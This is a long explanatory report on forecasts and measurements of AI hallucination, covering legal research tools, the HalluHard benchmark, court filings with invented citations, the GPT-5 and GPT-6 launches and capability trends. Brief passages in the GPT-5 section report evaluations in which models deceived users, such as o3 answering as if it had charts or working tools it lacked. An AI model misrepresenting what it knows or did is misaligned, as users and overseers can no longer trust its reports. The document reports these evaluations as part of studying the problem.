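Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI. The company granted access after that version came out, and Westlaw's tool did worse than the other two. Ask Practical Law AI was arguably too limited a product for a test of general legal research, but the researchers answer that Thomson Reuters marketed the underlying database for general research.

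The results do not cover the second version of LexisNexis's tool, which the company released after the test. LexisNexis explained that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues argue that a company could keep this promise by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, whatever the question. They also mention a report that Lexis+ AI cited cases supposedly decided in 2025 before that year had begun, so LexisNexis may not have kept even this narrow promise.

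The study refutes the "nearly zero" claim for the Thomson Reuters tools as they were in 2024, and LexisNexis's slogan if read broadly. It did not test CoCounsel. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17% to 33% as the hallucination rate for legal research systems that use retrieval. That range is accurate for the products tested, but the measurements were two years old by then, and the models behind such tools had improved a great deal.

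### HalluHard and web search

In the newer *HalluHard* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues tested better models that could search the web. They wrote or collected 950 starting questions, 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions came from the Stanford study. After the first answer, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The researchers prompt the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

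A checking program, with GPT-5-mini as its judge, then looks up the cited sources and reads them in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. For example, one answer cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but describes the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time.

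To save money, the researchers used 100 starting questions in each of the first three fields and checked five claims per answer. In programming, they judged each answer as a whole and counted it as hallucinated if it installed, imported or called something that does not exist. The table shows the percentage of claims, or of answers for programming, that were hallucinated by the two models they tested both with and without search.

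| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 45% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Research | 84% | 30% | 75% | 53% |
| Medical guidelines | 86% | 29% | 74% | 49% |
| Programming | 26% | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 54% | 38% |

The lowest hallucination rate with search was 30%, half the same model's rate without it. Fan and colleagues also report about 30% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in one passage, but their detailed results give 38%.

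Search did not help everywhere. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming with search than without it. GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on law with search, although the difference of two percentage points could easily be chance. How long GPT-5.2 reasoned made a bigger difference. At its highest reasoning setting and without search, it hallucinated on 26% of the legal claims. Looking up every answer, as Huang recommended, would help a lot in some subjects and not at all in others.

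For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted wrong references and unsupported claims separately. With search, the share of claims with a wrong reference fell from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell proportionally less, from 84% to 30% for Claude and from 74% to 52% for GPT. Search mostly fixed the problem of finding real sources. In many of the remaining errors, the model cited a real paper for something it doesn't contain, as the legal tools did.

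One cause is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, though the checking program could. GPT-5.2 Thinking cited more research papers, while Claude Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic sources. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why GPT-5.2 Thinking made more unsupported claims. If so, Claude did better partly because it chose sources that are easier to read, and better software for opening files could narrow the gap.

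Models make far fewer mistakes when they are given the text. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes Vectara's summary test, which supplies the document and so covers only the reading and writing steps. Hallucination rates on it can be below 5%. This test and HalluHard differ too much to compare directly, but their results suggest that models are fairly good at sticking to a short text and much worse when they must find and open a long one.

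Conversation adds another source of error. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer turned up again in later ones. The model generates each reply from the whole conversation, so it can reuse a reference it made up earlier much like any other text there.

HalluHard's rates are too high to describe everyday use. Half of its research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and it counts a true statement as hallucinated if the cited source does not support it. The automatic checker also makes mistakes. On a sample of more than 120 claims, its verdicts matched the joint verdict of two human graders 97% of the time for references but only 88% for content. The exact percentages are uncertain, but errors of that size could not explain the large drop in wrong references.

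### Why the count of court cases is not an error rate

News reports often cite the number of court cases with invented citations as evidence that hallucination is getting worse. The number comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiled him for the ABA Journal. eDiscovery Today (2025) found 149 cases in the database in June 2025. On 12 October 2026, according to the software vendor Vaquill, it listed 2,184, almost fifteen times as many, with 1,492 of them in the United States. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reported that a separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that October.

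Calculating an error rate also requires the number of filings that people prepared with AI, which nobody has counted. Suppose people prepare a million such filings in one year, and courts notice an invented case in 0.1% of them, or 1,000 filings. If use then grows tenfold while the rate falls to 0.02%, the count doubles to 2,000 even though AI has become five times more reliable.

The database also has limits, which Charlotin describes in *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers court decisions, so it leaves out the larger number of fake citations that never lead to one. It also includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Because a court may rule months after a filing, a new entry can involve an error made by an older model.

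The people caught filing hallucinated material are not typical users of legal research tools. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted by Willison, found that most of the American cases involved people representing themselves, often with free or cheap AI tools. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that those who filed such material most often used chatbots. Most entries in Social Science Space's analysis of the cases up to December 2025 identify no tool, but those named include the specialist AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis.

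In the same analysis, invented citations were the most common type of error, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations, partly because they are the easiest to catch. If lawyers moved from chatbots to tools with retrieval, the number of recorded errors could fall sharply while many misdescribed cases went unnoticed.

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in London. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a guest post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes the newspaper as understanding that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. Two judges called the explanation of how it came to be used "unsatisfactory". If the newspaper was right, this one case shows that looking for a source can produce an invented one.

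### What looking up achieved

Retrieval came closest to fulfilling Huang's forecast when questions were short and factual. GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA correctly from memory, while Fan and colleagues report 90% for GPT-4o with search and 95% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 with search. Since about 3% of the questions are faulty, 95% is near the maximum. The search scores may be slightly inflated, because SimpleQA's answers are public and a search could find them. In Google's FACTS tests, search helped less for a model that already scored well from memory. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% from memory and 84% with search.

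Longer answers on well-documented subjects also became quite reliable. OpenAI reported a false-claim rate of 1% or less for GPT-5's reasoning version when it could browse. A model that looks something up can avoid an error and still give the user an answer, whereas the models with the lowest closed-book error rates in late 2026 achieved them largely by declining to answer.

Huang's rule would have a model look up every answer. This is expensive, but a model that searched only when a subject seemed unfamiliar could skip the search when it needed one most. In a separate experiment without long answers or citations, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to guess about the obscure ones, perhaps because they had seen a little about them in training.

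The rule doesn't cover what the model does after the search, where many of the remaining errors arise. A further rule could require the model to check each finished sentence against its source, much as HalluHard's judge does. Fan and colleagues expect that more computing and better reading of full documents can reduce unsupported claims, but they think obscure facts will stay difficult because new ones keep appearing. Their view is closer to what Huang said in Hong Kong than to what he had said in March.

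## What was expected of GPT-5 and what was released

Sutskever, Habib and Huang each had a particular remedy in mind, but many other people expected the next flagship model to fix hallucination. From March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, until August 2025, that model was GPT-5. Forecasts about it went far beyond hallucination, and the boldest were that it would match human intelligence. These were implicitly forecasts about errors too, because a model that matched human intelligence could hardly keep making up court cases.

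### The rumor of March 2023

On 27 March 2023, thirteen days after GPT-4's release, the technology entrepreneur Siqi Chen (2023) wrote on Twitter that he had heard GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Chen, who did not name his source, added that everyone would "hotly debate" whether GPT-5 had achieved AGI, "which means it will".

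The claim became stronger as it was repeated. Fox Business' *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans* reported that OpenAI would release GPT-5 later that year, but Chen had mentioned only the end of training, which for GPT-4 came about seven months before release. He later explained that he had meant to describe what some people at OpenAI believed, not a consensus there.

OpenAI's leaders said at the time that they had not started training GPT-5, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI in hot seat over GPT-4 successor ambitions*. The same article repeated a report that GPT-4.5 would arrive in September or October 2023, which was more than a year too early. Chen's post is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI expected. It matters because it tied the name GPT-5 to AGI more than two years before there was a model with that name.

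### What OpenAI's executives said

The company's own executives made vaguer forecasts than Chen, but still ambitious ones. In January 2024 Altman said on Bill Gates's podcast that he expected important progress in reasoning and reliability. He said that if someone asked GPT-4 most questions 10,000 times, one of the answers would probably be pretty good, but the model could not always identify which one. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he expected the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to be as big as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That forecast was especially useful because other people could later measure both steps.

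The talk of PhDs goes back to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. She compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student in a talk at Dartmouth College's engineering school in June 2024, and said she expected PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" in about a year and a half. Headlines applied the remark to GPT-5, which she had not named, and often left out "for specific tasks."

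Her forecast, with those words included, arguably came true within three months. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which outscored people with doctorates on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. If those words are left out, the forecast describes a model as dependable as an expert on everything an expert does. A high score on hard questions doesn't show that a model is that dependable.

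In January 2025, after press reports of a coming breakthrough in "PhD-level" agents, Altman wrote on X that the hype was "out of control again", that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not release it the next month, and that people should cut their expectations "100x". But two weeks earlier he had written on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. He later gave people reasons to raise their expectations again. In July he told the comedian Theo Von that GPT-5 had answered a question he could not answer himself and that this had made him feel useless. On the eve of the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the battle station in Star Wars that destroys planets.

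### GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

GPT-4 had attracted rumors too. Before its release, a chart spread online showing it with 100 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Altman dismissed the chart in January 2023 and said people were "begging to be disappointed and they will be".

GPT-4 did not disappoint most people, though Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had forecast that it would. He has rarely expected too little. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had been useful only as a proof of concept. Companies including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley built GPT-4 into their products, and soon afterwards the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival.

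He again promised little when GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and this time the public agreed with him. He called it a "giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks". The newsletter Understanding AI describes this introduction as distinctly half-hearted. GPT-4.5 hallucinated less than GPT-4o, but people had been waiting for a different sort of improvement.

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that GPT-5 was late because it was straining OpenAI's computing capacity. Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025 and announced a further delay to GPT-5 in April, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. In Understanding AI's account, OpenAI had nothing that could live up to the name GPT-5, so it gave its giant new model a lower number. According to the newsletter, o1 should have been called GPT-5 because it was a dramatic improvement. The same models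 would then have come out in the same order, but the August 2025 model would probably have been called GPT-5.5, and nobody would have expected it to be AGI.

### The launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence" over all the company's earlier models, and said using it should feel like chatting with a helpful friend "with PhD‑level intelligence". In the presentation, Altman compared it to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. He did not call it AGI, and told reporters that it still lacked something important, the ability to keep learning after its release.

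According to the launch post, GPT-5 with reasoning did at least as well as experts in roughly half the cases on an internal test of work from more than 40 occupations, such as law and engineering. That is impressive, but less reliable than people expect an expert they hire to be.

Some of the charts in the presentation were wrong, and Altman admitted to a "mega chart screwup". A coding chart drew the bar for GPT-5 without reasoning (52.8%) taller than the bar for o3 (69.1%). Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 beats Gemini and Grok in tests* concluded that the numbers were right and that the bars had exaggerated a slight lead. That holds for the coding chart but not for one showing how often the models deceive users in coding tasks. That chart gave GPT-5 a rate of 50%, while OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives 17% for GPT-5 and 47% for o3.

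A fault in the product did more harm. GPT-5 in ChatGPT is several models. A fast one answers most questions, a slower reasoning model takes the harder ones, and a program called the router chooses between them. The day after the launch, Altman said that the router had been down for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT, so dissatisfied users could not go back to them. Users attached to GPT-4o's manner protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

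On the betting site Polymarket, the price of a bet that OpenAI would have the top-ranked model at the end of the month fell steeply during the presentation. Experienced testers were lukewarm. According to Wildeford in *GPT-5*, the early consensus was that the model was an incremental improvement, and the mathematician Daniel Litt had not noticed it getting better at mathematical work. The model also did worse than xAI's Grok 4 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, scoring 9.9% to Grok 4's 16%. In *GPT-5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the release, but pointed out that at least two of the new models were the best in their class.

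Marcus called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. He listed mistakes that users had found within hours, and argued that they all happened because language models still fail when a problem differs too much from their training data. He thought making the models bigger would not fix this. He was plainly right about the hype, much of which came from OpenAI. His diagnosis is harder to assess, because a list of mistakes can show that a fault exists but not how common it is or whether it is becoming less common.

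### How often GPT-5 got facts wrong

The launch post said that with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. It also said that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one. The system card gives the exact figures, 44% and 78%, but they refer to answers with at least one *major* error, a qualifier the launch post left out.

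For this test OpenAI used prompts representative of what people ask ChatGPT. Another language model, with web access, picked out the factual claims in each answer and checked them. Human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch errors the humans had missed. The table below shows the rates behind the percentages, taken from a chart OpenAI published. The last two columns are for SimpleQA, without web search.

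| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong, among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 44% | 52% |
| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 46% | 47% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 55% | 40% |

The test's prompts resemble real ones, so its results are directly relevant to ordinary use. About one in 21 of the reasoning model's answers contained a major error, compared with about one in nine of the fast model's. The router largely determined which model answered, so its failure on launch day may have made GPT-5 less accurate as well as less intelligent.

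Smaller errors were more common. The reasoning model averaged 7.2 correct claims per answer, which was 95.5% of its claims. It therefore made about 7.5 claims per answer, of which about 0.34 were wrong, or roughly one wrong claim, usually minor, in every three answers. GPT-5 clearly meets the standard of "fewer errors", but whether errors had become "rare in ordinary use" depends on whether minor ones count.

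The headline figures overstate the improvement for two reasons. The fast model made about a sixth fewer claims per answer than GPT-4o, so it had fewer chances to make an error. Measured per claim, its improvement was 26% rather than 44%. The 78% reduction is relative to o3, which did slightly worse than GPT-4o in this test even though it was newer and more powerful, so part of that reduction only reversed an increase in errors that OpenAI had introduced with o3.

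On SimpleQA, GPT-5's reasoning model did only slightly better than o3, with one percentage point more answers right and six points fewer wrong. But on prompts that ask for long answers, such as a biography of a notable person, it made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, even without web search. A likely reason is that a model writing a biography can leave out a detail such as a date of birth, while a SimpleQA question asks only for that detail. If so, GPT-5 was better than o3 at selecting what to include but had not learned many more facts.

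GPT-5 was also much less likely than o3 to answer as if it had information or tools it lacked. When OpenAI removed the charts from a set of questions about them, o3 still answered confidently 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. When the researchers disabled the models' browsing tools or made the tools return errors, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-5. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a test of questions that have no proper answer. GPT-5 recognized 53% of the questions it should have declined, up from 44% for o3.

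An outside check from the following weeks was consistent with OpenAI's figures. In a science-news report excerpted by Human Progress, the AI researcher Akari Asai says that GPT-5, working without internet access, invented or garbled half as many academic citations as GPT-4o but still got 39% of them wrong. It was therefore still unsafe to use for references from memory.

Personal experience was a poor guide to whether GPT-5 hallucinated less. Willison, who had early access, had not noticed any hallucinations in GPT-5, but he said the same of his recent use of o3 and Claude 4. In OpenAI's test, o3 made a major error in more than a fifth of its answers. An attentive programmer may ask questions that models handle well, or may miss some errors. Someone who had not noticed the earlier errors might not notice an 80% reduction in them.

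### The step from GPT-4

Whether GPT-5 was a disappointment depends on what people expected. Anyone who had believed Chen's rumor was bound to be disappointed. Altman told Fridman he expected the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to be as big as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and two research organizations published figures relevant to that forecast.

METR, which evaluates how well AI systems work on their own, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has the model attempt each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes.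 This figure measures the difficulty of the task, and GPT-5 usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used METR's results to calculate that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and that GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, which implies about five and a half minutes for GPT-4 and nine seconds for GPT-3.

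The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it also took less time, about 29 months instead of 33. The earlier 36-fold increase is about 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.4 months. The later 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. The pace had not slowed, which is why Epoch AI describes both steps as consistent with the long-term trend. Altman's forecast was close to correct on this measure.

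Most of the tasks behind this measure are software tasks with clear criteria for success, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier work. A 50% chance of success is also far from reliable. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A model can therefore match the trend and still make mistakes that annoy its users every day.

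Epoch AI also compared gains on ordinary benchmarks and found dramatic improvement both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This evidence is weaker. No single benchmark covers all three models well, because by the time GPT-5 appeared, leading models were getting over 90% on the tests where GPT-3 could score at all. Epoch AI therefore used different tests for each step, and picked ones that were widely cited at the time and that the older model had done poorly on. This left plenty of room for improvement, which made a large gain likely. But Epoch AI sometimes had to use later versions of GPT-4 as the starting point, which makes GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was.

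### Why the same pace looked slower

Very few people who tried GPT-5 in August 2025 had last used the GPT-4 of March 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 in between, and o3 was less than four months old. If time horizons double every 6.2 months, a model released 3.7 months after its predecessor should have a time horizon 2^(3.7/6.2) ≈ 1.5 times as long. GPT-5's was about that much longer than o3's, which was roughly an hour and a half. The full increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 25-fold, but someone who had used o3 all summer saw only the last 1.5-fold of it.

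Artificial Analysis (2025) tested GPT-5 on launch day. At its highest setting, the model ranked first on the company's index, but the gain over o3 was not comparable to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or even from GPT-4o to o1. This is consistent with METR's result because the two organizations measured from different starting points.

Competitors' releases added more steps. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks, according to a count by Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee that The Decoder reported. New leaders came much more often than before, but each improved on the last by less. The four models that Epoch AI lists as setting records on the index between September 2024 and April 2025 scored 136.6, 142.7,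 144.6 and 147.1. The last two gained only about two points each, but the total gain over those seven months was more than ten.

However, frequent releases cannot be the whole explanation. ChatGPT had run on GPT-3.5 for less than four months when GPT-4 appeared, and people noticed the improvement immediately. GPT-5 was a smaller improvement over the models just before it. An interviewee in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) pointed out that a company decides when accumulated minor changes become a major release. OpenAI had already put some of its most important changes into models with other names.

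The people who wrote about GPT-5 were the least likely to be impressed by it, because they already used o3, an earlier reasoning model, every day. For millions of other people, GPT-5 was their first reasoning model. Such models had been available to paying customers for almost a year, but Altman said shortly after the launch that fewer than 1% of free users and only 7% of Plus subscribers had been using one on a typical day. He said those shares had already risen to 7% and 24%.

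### The conclusion that progress was ending

Many people nevertheless concluded in August 2025 that AI was running out of room to improve. The computer scientist David Bader said in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* that "the improvements are slowing down" and were less dramatic than in the first couple of releases. An article from the University of Edinburgh asked in its title whether AI had just plateaued. In The New Yorker, Cal Newport wondered what would follow if AI never got much better than this. Understanding AI reported no big jump in six months and said that training models to reason might be reaching diminishing returns, but that this was hard to know.

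As Lee's count shows, Bader was right if he meant the size of the steps, but he was wrong if he meant the pace. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before, speeding up in about April 2024. GPT-5 launched well inside the faster period. Between o3 in April 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro that November, the best score rose by about seven points, or roughly twelve points a year. The estimates are uncertain by a few points, but the rate for models without reasoning had been only six points a year.

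Some critics drew the narrower conclusion that making models bigger had stopped working. GPT-5 was a poor test of that, because its gains came largely from other kinds of training. OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times as much computing to train GPT-4 as GPT-3. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4, and that GPT-5 did not use much more than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was a better test, and its lukewarm reception was relevant evidence, but most claims that scaling had stopped working were about GPT-5.

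Mowshowitz compared the mood to the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, when the Chinese reasoning model caused a panic about America's lead in AI. He thought people had overreacted to R1 and were now overreacting in the opposite direction, and he worried about the effect on policymakers in Washington.

Later results suggested that progress had not plateaued. In November 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor specialized in coding, at 2 hours and 42 minutes, which it considered on trend. The increase was again small, and the estimate's uncertainty range was 75 to 350 minutes. By May 2026, METR had warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. It added the warning on the day it published a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If horizons had doubled every 6.2 months from GPT-5's level, they would not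 have reached 16 hours until about January 2027. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that progress had sped up.

Mathematics changed even more. Litt had seen no noticeable improvement with GPT-5, but in September 2026, about a year after its release, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a collection of research-level problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, had scored 83.0%. Astra also contributed to a new result about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known since 2014 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are no more than 246 apart, and Astra helped lower that bound to 186, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported.

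### GPT-6

Soon after the GPT-5 launch, Altman told reporters that GPT-6 would follow sooner than GPT-5 had followed GPT-4, and it did. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than 13 months after GPT-5, despite a delay for safety testing. The model came from the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 AI chips at a site in Texas.

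This time the talk of AGI came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He called Astra a "generational leap" and ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The company did not officially call it AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Astra met Chen's old standard, that a heated debate about AGI proves it has arrived, but this is weak evidence about the model.

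OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, promised that "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." The results were strong but fell short of that promise. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. On the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, it scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for Sol, a larger gain than any GPT-5 made at its launch.

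GPT-6 Astra did not improve on its predecessor, Sol, on a wider test. Willison quotes Artificial Analysis as finding that both scored 61 on its overall index, five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Ten weeks later OpenAI released a minor update, GPT-6.2 Astra, which gained five points over GPT-6 Astra on the revised index, according to Artificial Analysis' November 2026 article on the release. In September 2026, people could have announced either another plateau or a revolution in AI, depending on whether they looked at this index or ARC-AGI-3.

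Hallucination fell again but did not end. OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 12.2% for Sol. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-6.2 Astra gave false answers to 59% of the questions it did not get right. GPT-5's rate had been considerably higher on the earlier version of the test. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra got two thirds of the questions right, it gave false answers to about a fifth of the whole set.

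## The forecasts that larger models would stop making simple mistakes

Well before GPT-5, people were expecting the next model to stop making silly mistakes. In June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT came out, Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander argued in public about what happens to such mistakes as models grow. Most of their examples were failures at things any adult can do, such as adding one trophy to two. Few were invented facts like those that later turned up in court filings.

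In *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described a cycle in which a company shows off a new model and somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks need true intelligence. Months or years later a bigger model does them easily, and the critics look for slightly harder ones. Alexander therefore expected that "in a year or two" OpenAI would release a model that was much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and that it would solve all the current problems. This forecast, and his bet about it with a reader called Vitor, concerned the image generator DALL-E, whose muddled pictures had started the argument, but his evidence came from language models.

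### Fifteen old questions

In January 2020 Marcus had published a list of unfinished sentences that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completed absurdly. It gave five as the total when one trophy was added to two on a table, and Creole as the fluent language of someone from the Greek island of Mykonos. Alexander gave nine of these sentences to the newest version of GPT-3, along with similar ones of his own in case OpenAI had patched Marcus's examples by hand. The newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. It gave three for the trophies and Greek for the islander. It still gave Spanish for someone from Trenton, New Jersey, but Alexander thought this was a fair guess, because Americans don't tell each other that they speak fluent English.

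Later in 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had listed failures of the original GPT-3. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 added that the person was now dead. Alexander tried six of these stories on the newer version and gave it 4.5 points. The newer version had the drinker take a sip to find out whether the grape juice had ruined the taste. It still failed on a story in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny objects that he already has one, where it had Penny add "He will like a bottom."

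Marcus's larger view was that language models lack something essential to human intelligence. Alexander did not claim to have refuted this view. He concluded only that none of Marcus's examples had identified what was lacking, because the next model got each of them right.

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. But he argued that they still had no working model of the physical and social world, and would keep failing at questions that needed one, even if they could now answer the questions he and Davis had published. He offered to bet that if GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, was basically the same design with more data, he and Davis would need only a day with it to find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. He conceded that there might be "fewer absolute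 howlers per attempt".

Davis also found that Alexander's method was flawed because it retested only the questions the old version got wrong. A model with a random 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly will fail about 50 of them. If someone asks the same model those 50 again, it will get about 25 right and seem to have improved, although nothing has changed. When Davis ran the full set of questions from the 2020 article on the newer version, he found a much smaller improvement, and some answers had become worse.

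The retest is also weak evidence about the effect of size, although the full title of Alexander's post is "My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs". Marcus identified the newer version as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 on human feedback, not by enlarging it.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander repeated that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists had soon disappeared. Marcus complained in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that Alexander had overstated his position by having him say that GPT's failures "prove" purely statistical AI to be a dead end. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more…*, the psychologist Steven Pinker admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. He still thought GPT-3 was not built to express intentions, and said this was why nobody used it to write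 a legal brief, except to show how well it could spoof one. Within about a year, lawyers were filing briefs that cited invented cases and had been written with ChatGPT's help.

Both forecasts have held up fairly well because they were about different mistakes. Most of the listed mistakes disappeared, as Alexander predicted, but users found plenty of new ones of the same kind in GPT-5 within hours of its release, more than three years after Marcus predicted them. Alexander also seems to have won his bet about pictures, but only on his second claim of victory. *Gary Marcus*, an index of Alexander's posts that mention Marcus, lists "I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months" and, much later, "Now I Really Won That AI Bet".

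Alexander was less clearly right that size alone would fix the mistakes. Models kept making the most famous simple mistake of the following years after several increases in size.

### The r's in "strawberry"

In August 2024, TechCrunch's *Why AI can't spell 'strawberry'* reported that GPT-4o and Claude both counted two r's in "strawberry", which has three. The mistake became a popular joke because these models could write essays and solve equations.

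The usual explanation is that a language model receives text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens are chunks of text, either whole words or parts of words, and a program replaces each one with a number before the model receives it. The Argument, an online magazine, gives the example of "strawberry" split into "st", "raw" and "berry". To count the r's, the model must have learned that "raw" contains one and "berry" contains two, and must then add them. The AI researcher Matthew Guzdial, quoted in SecWest's *The "Strawberry R Counting" Problem in LLMs*, explains that a model has an encoding of what "the" means but doesn't know about its T, H and E. A model can still spell "strawberry" correctly, because it only has to output the right chunks in order.

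The writer in The Argument was not convinced by this, since "strawberry" is a very common word and its chunks should be familiar however the program splits it. But familiarity with a word doesn't help much with counting its letters, because people rarely write down how many r's a word contains. A stronger objection is that models can usually write a word out letter by letter, which gives every letter its own token, and then count. So part of the fault was that the models did not spell the word out first.

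Reasoning models can spell out a word to count its letters without being told to. According to Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 spelled out DEEPSEEK and counted its Ds correctly, unlike DeepSeek-V3. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, an August 2024 post on the linguists' blog Language Log, raised the question of whether an OpenAI project called Strawberry would add the ability to count. Two weeks later, OpenAI released the project's model as o1, its first reasoning model.

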